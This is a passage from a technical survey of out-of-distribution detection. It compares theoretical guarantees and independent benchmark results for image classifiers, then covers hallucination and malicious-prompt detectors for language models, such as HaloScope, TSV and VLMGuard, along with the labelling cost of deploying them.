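The third theorem assumes that test unknowns come from the same distribution, P_out, as the unknowns in the wild data, so even a perfect proof of it would not apply to SAL's tests on unseen unknowns.

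### Abstaining on arbitrary test inputs

PQ learning doesn't require test inputs to follow a mixture formula. Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser introduced it in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). The letters stand for the training distribution P and a test distribution Q, which can be anything and may even come from an adversary. The learner receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and it can abstain instead of predicting a class. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses disagreement between classifiers:

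1. Choose a set of allowed classifiers, and train one of them, h, on the labelled data.
2. Search the set for a classifier c that agrees with h on all the labelled inputs but disagrees on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, abstain from now on wherever they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that is left.

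The argument assumes that the correct classifier belongs to the allowed set and that h makes no errors on the labelled inputs. The correct classifier then agrees with h on all of them, so the search in step 2 includes it. If the search finds no large disagreement, h must be correct on nearly all the remaining test inputs. The method rarely abstains on new inputs from P, because there are at most 1/ε rejected regions and none contains a labelled input.

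With n labelled and n unlabelled inputs, the share of test inputs that the classifier misclassifies and the share of inputs from P on which it abstains are both on the order of √(V/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. V is the VC dimension of the allowed set. If V is 100, √(V/n) is 10% when n is 10,000 and 1% when n is a million. The bound doesn't limit abstention under Q, so the algorithm may reject every test input if they are all unfamiliar.

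The guarantee may not cover inputs from new classes. Suppose each allowed classifier divides the number line with a single cut, and the labelled data put class A at 1 to 3 and class B at 5 to 7. Cuts between 3 and 5 disagree about an input at 4, so the algorithm can abstain there. All these cuts put an input at 100 in class B, so the algorithm accepts that prediction. If the input belongs to a new class, the prediction is wrong, and the guarantee doesn't apply because no allowed classifier is correct. To cover new classes, the developer would have to include classifiers that label some regions "unknown", which would increase V and therefore the amount of data needed.

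Step 2 is also hard to compute. The developer can turn it into an ordinary training problem by giving each test input the opposite label from h and giving the labelled inputs a very large weight. The guarantee then requires finding a classifier that minimises the weighted error, which is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for linear classifiers. A neural network trained by gradient descent may miss a disagreement that exists, and the algorithm would then accept inputs it should reject.

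*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives efficient algorithms for some simple sets of classifiers, such as decision trees, when the training data follow a standard distribution such as a Gaussian. Photographs don't follow these distributions, so there is still no efficient guarantee of this kind for image classifiers.

### Limiting the share of false flags

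Conformal p-values can limit the share of flagged inputs that are really known, with a score trained on known data alone. Marandon, Lei and colleagues, in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (2022), showed how to train the score on the unlabelled test data as well without losing this control. Their method, AdaDetect, has four steps:

1. Split the known data into a training part and a calibration part.
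2. Mix the calibration inputs with the unlabelled test inputs, and train a classifier to separate this pool from the training part.
3. Use the classifier's output as the detection score, and compute a conformal p-value for each test input from the calibration scores.
4. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

The p-values are valid even though the test inputs also help choose the score. This reuse would normally invalidate them, but here the classifier is trained without information about which inputs in the pool are for calibration and which are for testing. If a test input is known, swapping it with a calibration input doesn't change the trained classifier, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, as conformal methods require.

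The classifier in step 2 estimates the density ratio of Blanchard and colleagues, so AdaDetect can learn what the unknowns in the test data look like. However, if 100 of 1,000 test inputs are unknown, adding 1,000 calibration inputs to the pool lowers the share of unknowns from 10% to 5%. A smaller calibration set would make the unknowns easier to learn but the p-values coarser.

For a target t, the expected share of false flags is at most t times the share of known inputs in the test data. With a target of 10% and 900 known inputs out of 1,000, the limit is 9%. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds even when the score is poor, and it doesn't limit how many unknowns are missed.

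An operator might also calibrate with stored deployment data, which can contain unknowns. Bashari, Sesia and Romano, in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), showed that this contamination typically pushes the false-alarm rate below the nominal level but also reduces detection. Suppose 5 of 99 calibration inputs are unknowns with the five lowest scores. At the 5% level, the detector then flags a new input only if it scores below the highest of those five. This flags very few known inputs but also misses many unknowns. The paper's remedy is to have people check a limited number of the most suspicious calibration inputs and remove the unknowns among them.

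### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | What it bounds | Data needed | Main assumptions | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal p-values | False-alarm rate | Known calibration data | New known inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data | Covariate shift; calibrating on training data |
| Density ratio | Missed unknowns, relative to the best detector with the same false-alarm rate | Known and wild data | The known part of the wild data matches the labelled data | Covariate shift; unknowns from a new source |
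| Open-category threshold | Missed-unknown rate | Known and wild data, plus π or an upper bound on it | The same, and an admissible score if π is only a bound | Setting π too low; covariate shift; unknowns from a new source |
| SAL's theorems | Filter errors, and the detector's risk relative to the best available | Labelled known data and wild data, both far larger than the number of parameters | A gradient gap for every good classifier; a small R*; a smooth loss | Unknowns from a new source; covariate shift; M′ above 1, for the printed δ(T) |
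| PQ learning | Wrong predictions on accepted test inputs, and abstention on inputs from the training distribution | Labelled data and unlabelled test data | The correct classifier is in the allowed set; exact minimisation of error | New classes that the set can't express; approximate training; a new test distribution |
| AdaDetect | Expected share of flags that are false | Known data and the unlabelled test inputs | Known test inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data | Covariate shift; a classifier that can tell calibration inputs from test inputs during training |

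## Do the gains hold up in independent tests?

Most of the evidence for virtual outliers comes from the researchers who invented the methods, and each group chose its own networks, settings and test sets. In 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5* compared about 40 methods under one protocol. It is not fully independent, because Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li, who helped develop VOS, also worked on it, but their involvement makes it unlikely that the team ran VOS incorrectly.

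### VOS and NPOS under one protocol

The OpenOOD team trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, three times with each method. The known data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, which consists of 200 of the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The team tuned detection scores on a separate set of unknowns whose classes did not appear in the tests, and kept the published settings of the training methods where it could. These are some of the average AUROCs:

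| Method | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | None | 88.0% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Energy | None | 87.6% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | None | 90.6% | 81.6% | 93.2% |
| ASH | None | 75.3% | 82.4% | 93.9% |
| VOS | Virtual | 87.7% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| NPOS | Virtual | 89.8% | 79.4% | 94.5% |
| Outlier exposure | Real | 94.8% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

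VOS adds virtual outliers to an energy-based detector, so the plain energy score is the natural comparison. Across three sets of known data and two kinds of unknowns, the two methods are within 0.4 points of each other in five of the six comparisons. The exception is far unknowns for CIFAR-100, where VOS scores 81.3% against 79.8%. Du and colleagues reported a much clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, but they measured it in FPR95 and on other unknowns. VOS might do better with settings tuned for this network, since the closely related STUD was very sensitive to the weight of the outlier loss, but that tuning would require labelled unknowns.

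NPOS scores 94.5% on far unknowns for ImageNet-200, which is 1.3 points above the nearest-neighbour score and the best result of any training method that uses no outlier images. On near unknowns, it has the lowest result in the ImageNet-200 table, almost four points below the softmax baseline. Ordinary data augmentation can match the far result with less computation. With AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each image, ASH reached 94.7% on far unknowns and 82.9% on near ones.

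Real outliers helped most when they resembled the test unknowns. The team trained the CIFAR classifiers with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, and one of the near test sets, Tiny ImageNet, also comes from ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised AUROC on near unknowns from the softmax baseline's 80.3% to 88.3%, but its AUROC on far unknowns was 81.4%, a point below the nearest-neighbour score's. On far unknowns for ImageNet-200, outlier exposure did worse than the softmax baseline.

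### ImageNet scale, and what the benchmark leaves out

*OpenOOD v1.5* has no results for VOS or NPOS on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, because the team lacked the computing power to train them. The best methods at this scale don't change how the classifier is trained. With a ResNet-50, ASH reached 78.2% on near unknowns and 95.7% on far ones, compared with 76.0% and 85.2% for the softmax baseline. Adding AugMix raised ASH's near result to 82.2%, the highest in the study. But ASH is not a safe default, because it did much worse on transformers, a different type of network.

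The benchmark covers only image classifiers, but VOS got its strongest published results on object detectors. The benchmark also omits Dream-OOD and the wild-data methods WOODS and SAL. In his thesis, Du tests Dream-OOD with 100 ImageNet classes and with CIFAR-100 as the known data, and he tests SAL with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. So it is an open question how well either method performs with all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

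The wild-data results would also look different under the benchmark's rule that training outliers and test unknowns must not share classes. The first version of OpenOOD allowed such overlap, which, according to the later paper, turned detection into an easy supervised classification problem. The main experiments for WOODS and SAL deliberately break this rule, because wild data is meant to contain the unknowns that a system will meet. That is a fair test of a system that meets the same kinds of unknowns repeatedly, but not of one that keeps meeting new kinds. The independent evidence for these methods is narrower. It includes Geng and colleagues' rerun on near unknowns, in which SAL did better than WOODS, and Shah's test of WOODS on apple leaves.

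OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six rankings and accepts new submissions. As of January 2026, the latest item in its news list was the launch announcement from June 2023.

### Known objects in the "unknown" test sets

A benchmark can mislead even when every method runs under the same conditions. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the usual test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as unknown only if it showed no object from the 1,000 known classes, even in the background.

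| Test set | Images that contain a known object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy half | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard half | 41.6% |
| 360 categories dropped from ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping class lists. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". In other cases, a photograph happens to include an ImageNet object, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

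These errors lower the scores of better detectors more. In one example, a picture of a flying fox has oranges in the background. A strong classifier recognises the oranges, which are a known class, and accepts the image, so the benchmark counts an error. A weaker one mistakes the picture for a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejects the image, which the benchmark counts as correct.

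When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the softmax baseline and by 33.2 points for a score based on Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore reduced the Mahalanobis score's measured advantage by about seven points on each dataset.

The contamination affects how to read several earlier results. Vaze and colleagues' plain classifier had an AUROC of 72.8% on the "harder ImageNet test", which is the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. If the contaminated images score like any other known images, a perfect detector would reach only about 79% there, because it would do no better than chance on 41.6% of the supposed unknowns. The classifier was therefore closer to the best possible result than its score suggests. The benchmark's hard half also supplies half of the near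 test for ImageNet-1K in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which lowers the best possible AUROC on that test to about 90%. NPOS's poor results on scene photographs when all 1,000 ImageNet classes were known may also be partly an artefact, since a detector should accept a scene that contains a known object.

As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They checked all 5,879 images themselves and sorted them into 64 classes, so that an average would not hide a complete failure on one class. The best detector they tested, a large pretrained network with the Mahalanobis score, still made errors on near unknowns that flaws in the test set don't explain. It accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

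They also assembled 17 simple tests with synthetic images, such as an all-black picture, which a failed camera might produce. Some of the tests were new and some came from earlier work. The Mahalanobis score failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one modern convolutional network, it accepted every black, white and grey image as known.

### New style mistaken for new class

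Differences in style between known and unknown images can make mediocre detectors look better, whereas contamination makes good ones look worse. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test set that minimises these differences. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the 1,000 standard classes, so known and unknown images were collected the same way. They removed any class that includes a known class or falls within one, all living organisms (because ImageNet's hierarchy handles them inconsistently), and pairs that people can't tell apart by eye, such as the viola and the violin. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

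Yang and colleagues then applied nine detection scores to 13 convolutional networks. These are the average AUROCs for some of them on the new set and on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source:

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM (combines features and logits) | 88.9% | 79.8% |
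| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |

On ImageNet-OOD, none of the nine scores beats the 2016 baseline by as much as one point. ASH is 0.3 points below the baseline, though it was 5.5 points above it elsewhere.

Known objects left in the new set could also produce this result, since they shrink the differences between detectors. Some probably remain, because the final check of the images took six hours, which is less than a second per image if one person did it. But a second experiment supports the explanation based on style. Yang and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a sketch of a known class a more "known" score than a photograph of an unknown one. The older softmax baseline did so in 46.4% of pairs, and the newer energy and ViM scores in 39.9% and 31.8%, all below the 50% expected by chance.

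*OpenOOD v1.5* found the same weakness in full-spectrum detection, where corrupted, restyled and resampled images of known classes still count as known. On ImageNet-1K, AUROC on near unknowns fell by more than ten points for most methods, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for the softmax baseline. In use, many of the mistakes behind this drop would be false alarms on familiar objects.

*ImageNet-OOD* covers only detection scores applied after training, so it doesn't show whether virtual outliers make a detector more sensitive to style. But the VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD papers took most of their unknowns from other datasets, where sensitivity to style would improve the results. A test with known and unknown images from the same source would be more convincing.

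### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better test sets and scores cannot fix the approach. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, while confidence-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Neither measurement establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution, which is what an operator wants to know.

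They support the point about features with a classifier trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but its Mahalanobis score separated them from dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees labelled features of both known and unknown images, to measure how much of the error comes from the features themselves. They argue that no score based on those features can correct the oracle's mistakes. This is slightly overstated, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. The oracle still shows that the features often contain more information than current scores extract. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more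 than ten points on average. However, choosing those directions required the unknown images, and the best directions for one test set made detection worse on others.

Confidence can be misleading for both known and unknown inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects, which gives a classifier good reason to be unsure of the label, and confidence scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. ImageNet classifiers were also as confident about the "striped" pictures in Textures as about known images. This is weaker evidence, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that those pictures often show zebras, an ImageNet class.

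The scores could still be useful proxies even if they don't measure the right thing. ASH's 95.7% on far unknowns is a good result for many purposes. The critique is most damaging for near unknowns, where the features that would reveal a new class are the ones a network is least likely to learn from the known classes.

Li and colleagues extend their argument to training with outliers. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. The network learned to reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. This is an extreme case because it used only two kinds of outlier, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that the variety of outliers matters.

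Their test of outlier exposure is closer to practice. It used CIFAR-10 as the known data and the same 597 outlier classes as *OpenOOD v1.5*. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, and accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance fell by more than ten points. Two of the three datasets used to measure that accuracy, STL-10 and CINIC-10, include images from ImageNet. The outliers also came from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to treat ImageNet's style as a sign that an input is unknown.

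Li and colleagues did not test virtual outliers, and their argument applies to these only in part. VOS trains its detector to separate known features from synthetic ones, so it compares distributions rather than labels, but the synthetic distribution may be the wrong one. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution, and methods that rank inputs by the density ratio of wild to known data come closest to this. The objection about confidence still applies to SAL's filter, because the gradients it uses depend on how unsure the classifier is.

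### What large pretrained models change

A network pretrained on a large, varied collection of images should have features that aren't needed to classify cats and trucks. *OpenOOD v1.5* tested whether such pretraining helps detection on ImageNet-1K, using CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. A linear classifier on top of DINOv2's features beat a network trained only on ImageNet in every detection test. CLIP, without further training, was better on far unknowns but had mixed results on near ones. The team did not fine-tune either model, so the comparison doesn't show what outlier training would add. Pretraining may also explain why NPOS did better in its original tests, which used a fine-tuned CLIP model, than in the benchmark, which used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

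More recently, Li and colleagues found that detection improves with scale, but that many unknown images still go undetected. With the softmax score, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images as known, and the largest DINOv2 model accepted 56%. On Textures, the figures were 66% and 48%. Even the oracle, which learns from labelled unknowns, had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD with the largest model's features. Existing scores had a considerably larger error, so detectors that use pretrained features could still be improved.

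The kind of pretraining matters as well as the amount. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that labelled pretraining on ImageNet-21K greatly improved feature-based detection scores. Several CLIP-pretrained models were more accurate on the known classes but surprisingly poor at detection, and CLIP without fine-tuning did worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

Pretraining also makes it less clear what a benchmark measures. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K has already been trained on labelled examples of the "unknown" classes. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that such models had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but almost the same accuracy on known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial advantage on the NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K. The two results are compatible if the benefit comes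 from training on the same images and not merely the same classes, since only one of NINCO's 64 classes takes its images from ImageNet-21K. The studies also used different scores, which could explain the difference.

For most applications, prior exposure is useful. A system that must reject fur seals benefits from a model that saw them in pretraining, and they still count as unknown because they are not one of the task's classes. But this exposure makes a good score on web photographs weaker evidence of how the model will handle objects that were also missing from the pretraining data, such as a new type of vehicle or a fault that no one has photographed.

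## Does the approach work for language models?

Large language models sometimes give fluent answers that are false or unsupported, called hallucinations. Researchers applied the wild-data idea to this problem by treating a model's stored answers as a mixture of truthful and false ones. HaloScope, the first method of this kind, did well in its original tests on models from 2022 and 2023, but in a June 2026 benchmark it usually did worse than a simple confidence score. TSV, a successor that also trains on a few labelled answers, has better results, but the benchmark did not include it.

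*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses the wild-data formula with truthful answers in place of known inputs and false answers in place of unknown ones, so π is the share of false answers. WOODS and SAL have a labelled set of known inputs in addition to the mixture. HaloScope has no corresponding set of verified answers, so it needs another way to tell which part of the mixture is truthful.

### How HaloScope sorts answers

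The method has six steps:

1. Let the model answer a collection of questions. For each question and answer, record the embedding, which is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes at the last token (a word or part of a word).
2. Subtract the average embedding from each one to get fᵢ.
3. Find the k directions v₁, …, vₖ in which the embeddings are most spread out. These are the top singular vectors, and each has a singular value σⱼ that measures the spread.
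4. Give each answer the membership score ζᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩².
5. Label answers that score above a threshold T "hallucinated" and the rest "truthful".
6. Train a small neural network to predict these labels from the embeddings. Its output is the detection score for new answers.

SAL's gradient filter uses a similar projection but measures distance from the average of the labelled known data. HaloScope measures it from the average of the mixture, on the assumption that most answers are truthful and false ones lie farther out.

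Suppose truthful and false answers form two tight groups a distance D apart along a single top direction, and a fraction π of the answers are false. The average then lies πD from the truthful group and (1 − π)D from the false one, so their scores, the squared projections, are π²D² and (1 − π)²D². If 20% of the answers are false, the false ones score 16 times as high as the truthful ones. If half are false, the scores are equal. If 70% are false, the truthful answers score more than five times as high, and the filter labels them "hallucinated".

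### The original results

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four question-answering datasets with two families of open models, LLaMA-2-chat (7 and 13 billion parameters) and OPT (6.7 and 13 billion). AUROC here measures how well the scores separate truthful answers from false ones. These are the results for the smaller LLaMA-2 model:

| Dataset | HaloScope | Perplexity | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
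| TruthfulQA (questions that invite misconceptions) | 78.6% | 56.8% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 77.4% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 76.4% | 69.5% | 74.7% |
| TyDiQA-GP (reading comprehension) | 94.0% | 78.5% | 80.4% |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. HaloScope outperformed every competing method on all four datasets, but by less than two points on TriviaQA and CoQA. As with SAL, the trained classifier did better than the filter score alone.

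A classifier trained on fully labelled answers reached an AUROC of 81.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.6% for HaloScope. That gap is too small to interpret, because HaloScope's own score varied by a similar amount. It was 75.5% with 500 unlabelled answers instead of 512, and 76.4% with a different random split of the data.

HaloScope also seemed to transfer between datasets. Du and colleagues applied the top directions from TriviaQA to TruthfulQA and got an AUROC of 76.3%. But they still trained the classifier on unlabelled TruthfulQA answers, so the test shows that the directions transfer but doesn't show whether a finished detector would. They acknowledge that a drastic shift between the unlabelled and test data still affects performance.

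### TSV: a few labels and a steering vector

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, argue that a language model's embeddings are poorly suited to this task, because training rewards the model for predicting the next word and not for separating true statements from false ones. Their method learns a "truthfulness separator vector" (TSV), written v, and adds it to the numbers h that the model computes at one intermediate layer:

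h ← h + λv.

The strength λ is 5. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the operator adds the vector only when checking a finished answer, so it doesn't change what the model writes. Training has two stages:

1. Start with a few answers labelled "truthful" or "hallucinated", 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets. Adjust v so that the final embeddings of each kind gather around their own centre.
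2. Assign provisional labels to the unlabelled answers, in the same proportions as in the labelled set. Add the 128 most confident ones to the training data, and train again.

Park and colleagues compared TSV with HaloScope on newer models. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3.1 8B, along with SAPLMA, an ordinary classifier trained on the embeddings of fully labelled answers:

| Dataset | Perplexity | HaloScope | SAPLMA | TSV |
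|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 71.4% | 70.6% | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| TriviaQA | 76.3% | 76.2% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 52.6% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 85.8% |
| NQ Open (general knowledge) | 50.3% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 76.1% |

HaloScope no longer beats perplexity on the first two datasets. But on all four datasets with Qwen-2.5 7B, it beats every other method that trains without labels.

Most of TSV's advantage comes from the vector and the labelled answers. On TruthfulQA, the first stage alone reached an AUROC of 80.9%, and the unlabelled answers added 3.3 points. On the other datasets, they added 3.2 to 4.9 points. This gain is useful, but the unlabelled mixture now supplements labelled data.

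### A less favourable benchmark

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors under one protocol, with 17 datasets and four main models. These are the average AUROCs on question answering:

| Detector | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 60.6% | 60.9% | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Perplexity | 76.0% | 71.2% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| SAPLMA | 81.0% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 74.0% |

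The benchmark also covers summarisation, mathematics, science, code, tool use, questions in several languages and answers based on retrieved documents. Across these tasks and question answering, perplexity beat HaloScope in 27 of 32 comparisons.

Du and Li co-authored this benchmark, as they did *OpenOOD v1.5*, so hostility to HaloScope is unlikely to explain its poor result. The set-up may explain part of it, because the benchmark by default averages the embeddings of all the tokens in an answer, whereas HaloScope originally used only the last token. In a related method for detecting malicious prompts, switching from the last token to an average lowered AUROC from 92.0% to 87.5%. Even so, an operator would want a method that is less sensitive to such choices.

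### VLMGuard: the same scheme for malicious prompts

A related method, *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; since revised), applies HaloScope's scheme to the prompts users send to a vision-language model, which accepts images and text. It treats stored prompts as a mixture of benign and malicious ones. Its score and second-stage classifier are nearly the same as HaloScope's.

In the main tests, only 0.5% of the stored prompts were malicious. VLMGuard's average AUROC over three test settings was 93.0% with LLaVA-1.6 7B and 94.8% with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. GPT-5.4 did best among the methods without access to these models' internals, reaching 89.4% when asked to judge the prompts directly.

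The scheme may work better for malicious prompts than for false answers because malicious prompts are rare and often unusual in content or form. But rarity doesn't fully explain the results, since AUROC was still 95.8% when 90% of the stored prompts were malicious. The calculation with two tight groups predicts reversed labels in that case. Malicious prompts may be more scattered than benign ones, or tuning on labelled examples may have led to settings that avoid the reversal.

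### Is a false answer like an unknown input?

An unknown image belongs to none of the training classes, so a classifier can't label it correctly. A false answer, however, may or may not resemble a language model's training data. For example, one TruthfulQA question is about who first started Tesla Motors. "Elon Musk" is wrong, but he is much more closely associated with the company than its founders, Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning, so a model could easily assign the false answer a higher probability. With LLaMA-2 on TruthfulQA, perplexity distinguished true from false answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 56.8%), which fits this explanation.

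A familiar question can also get a false answer because the world has changed. Suppose a model names the British prime minister correctly, but a change of government then makes the answer false. The question and answer still have the same embedding, so every score computed from it stays the same. An image classifier has a similar problem when a wolf has the same features as a dog, but better features could separate the two animals. No analysis of the question and answer alone can reveal a change of government. Conversely, a model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly if the prompt contains a passage with the answer, as in CoQA.

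The third weakness is that HaloScope relies on the directions in which embeddings vary most to separate true answers from false ones, but answers also vary in length, topic and style. Suppose one component of an embedding reflects length, with a standard deviation of 3, and another separates true from false answers by a distance D. If 20% of the answers are false, the variance along the second component is 0.2 × 0.8 × D². This exceeds the variance due to length, which is 9, only if D is above 7.5. If D is smaller, the top direction measures length. Using several directions can include the truth component, but HaloScope gives it less weight because its singular value is smaller.

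The VLMGuard paper contains direct evidence of this problem. When Fang and colleagues paraphrased benign prompts by translating them into another language and back, the prompts' projection scores rose and overlapped much more with those of malicious prompts. They acknowledge that the top directions can reflect phrasing, style and prompt length. The trained classifier kept the two groups better separated, which supports their case for the second stage.

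Even detectors trained on labelled answers can learn the wrong signal. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that use a model's internal states on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers to one of the dataset's three tasks, turning structured data into text, and in about half of its answers to the other two. A rule that flagged every answer to that first task reached an AUROC of 71.2%, slightly better than the 70.4% of SAPLMA, one of the detectors. When they trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, AUROCs fell to between 48% and 55%.

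Dubanowska and colleagues did not test HaloScope or TSV. TSV transferred much better in its own paper, where a vector trained on TruthfulQA reached 79.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 84.0% for one trained on TriviaQA itself. But both datasets consist of short factual questions, so they differ less than RAGTruth and SQuAD do. Embeddings do seem to contain information related to truth, judging by SAPLMA's results in *OpenHalDet*. It is hard to find that information without labels and to make a detector rely on it when the task changes.

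### The labels used in tuning and evaluation

Du and colleagues describe HaloScope as needing no human annotation, but they used a validation set of 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T. On TruthfulQA, that is about one labelled answer for every five unlabelled ones. They could also have used the labels to find which settings gave hallucinated answers higher scores than truthful ones, which they couldn't have learned from the unlabelled mixture alone.

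They also chose where within a layer to take the embeddings. For the smaller OPT model, AUROC on TruthfulQA was 69.0% at the layer's output and 73.2% at an earlier point. Their main results use the 73.2% figure, so they appear to have chosen the location by looking at test performance.

TSV and VLMGuard also each used about 100 labelled validation examples. TSV used these in addition to its 32 or 64 labelled training answers. In two of VLMGuard's three settings, the unlabelled mixture contained only four or six malicious prompts. At least half of the prompts in the original datasets were malicious, so the validation set probably contained many more malicious examples than the mixture.

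The labels used for evaluation are uncertain too. HaloScope's tests counted an answer as truthful if it scored above 0.5 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. People wrote the reference answers, and a true answer that is worded differently can score below 0.5. Park and colleagues repeated some of their tests using GPT-4o to judge truthfulness. On TruthfulQA with Qwen-2.5 7B, HaloScope's AUROC fell from 81.3% to 63.4%, while TSV's barely changed, at 87.3% and 87.2%. With LLaMA-3.1 8B, HaloScope's fell from 70.6% to 63.3% and TSV's from 84.2% to 75.1%. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from predicting similarity to the reference wording.

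### Which models have the tests covered?

None of these papers applies the methods to the internals of a current frontier model. HaloScope, TSV and VLMGuard all need embeddings, which outside researchers can get only from models with published weights. The largest models tested with HaloScope and TSV include LLaMA-3.1 70B, and the largest tested with VLMGuard is Qwen2.5-VL 72B. The papers use GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o only as judges. A company could run the methods on its own closed models, and an operator could use VLMGuard with a small open model to screen prompts before they reach a closed one.

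Results from small models don't reliably predict those from larger ones. VLMGuard performed better with larger Qwen models. But on TruthfulQA, TSV's AUROC fell from 84.2% with LLaMA-3.1 8B to 76.6% with the 70B version, and HaloScope's fell from 70.6% to 67.4%.

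## How much human labelling does a deployed system still need?

A system trained without labelled outliers still needs people to label its known classes and help choose its settings before launch. For as long as it runs, it also needs them to check its performance and decide what to do with the inputs it flags, and over time this work can require more labels than the training set did.

### Labels needed before launch

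Du and colleagues gave SAL 25,000 labelled images for the known classes alone. Developers usually still use labelled unknowns to choose a method's settings. WOODS was tuned on images labelled as unknown, and HaloScope on 100 labelled answers. For VOS, Du reports separate experiments on four settings: the number of outliers per class, the size of the feature store, the weight β, and the training step at which the method starts.

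Known data are enough to set some of these values, such as SAL's filter threshold, but they help little in setting β, as the results for STUD showed.

When unknowns are rare, building a validation set takes a lot of labelling. If a system misses about 5% of unknowns, measuring that rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 460 unknowns. If 1% of inputs are unknown, someone would have to label about 46,000 random inputs to find that many.

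### What the alarms cost

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unknown. Its detector accepts 95% of known inputs and 1.88% of unknown ones (SAL's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100). It flags about 98 of the unknown inputs, but also 495 of the 9,900 known ones, so about 83% of its alarms are false. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 49 hours, including 41 on known inputs.

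The same calculation for other detectors and other shares of unknowns gives:

| Detector | Unknowns per 10,000 inputs | Unknowns caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Reviews per unknown caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 of 42.81% (ASH on CIFAR-100) | 100 | 57 | 495 | 90% | 10 |
| FPR95 of 1.88% (SAL) | 100 | 98 | 495 | 83% | 6 |
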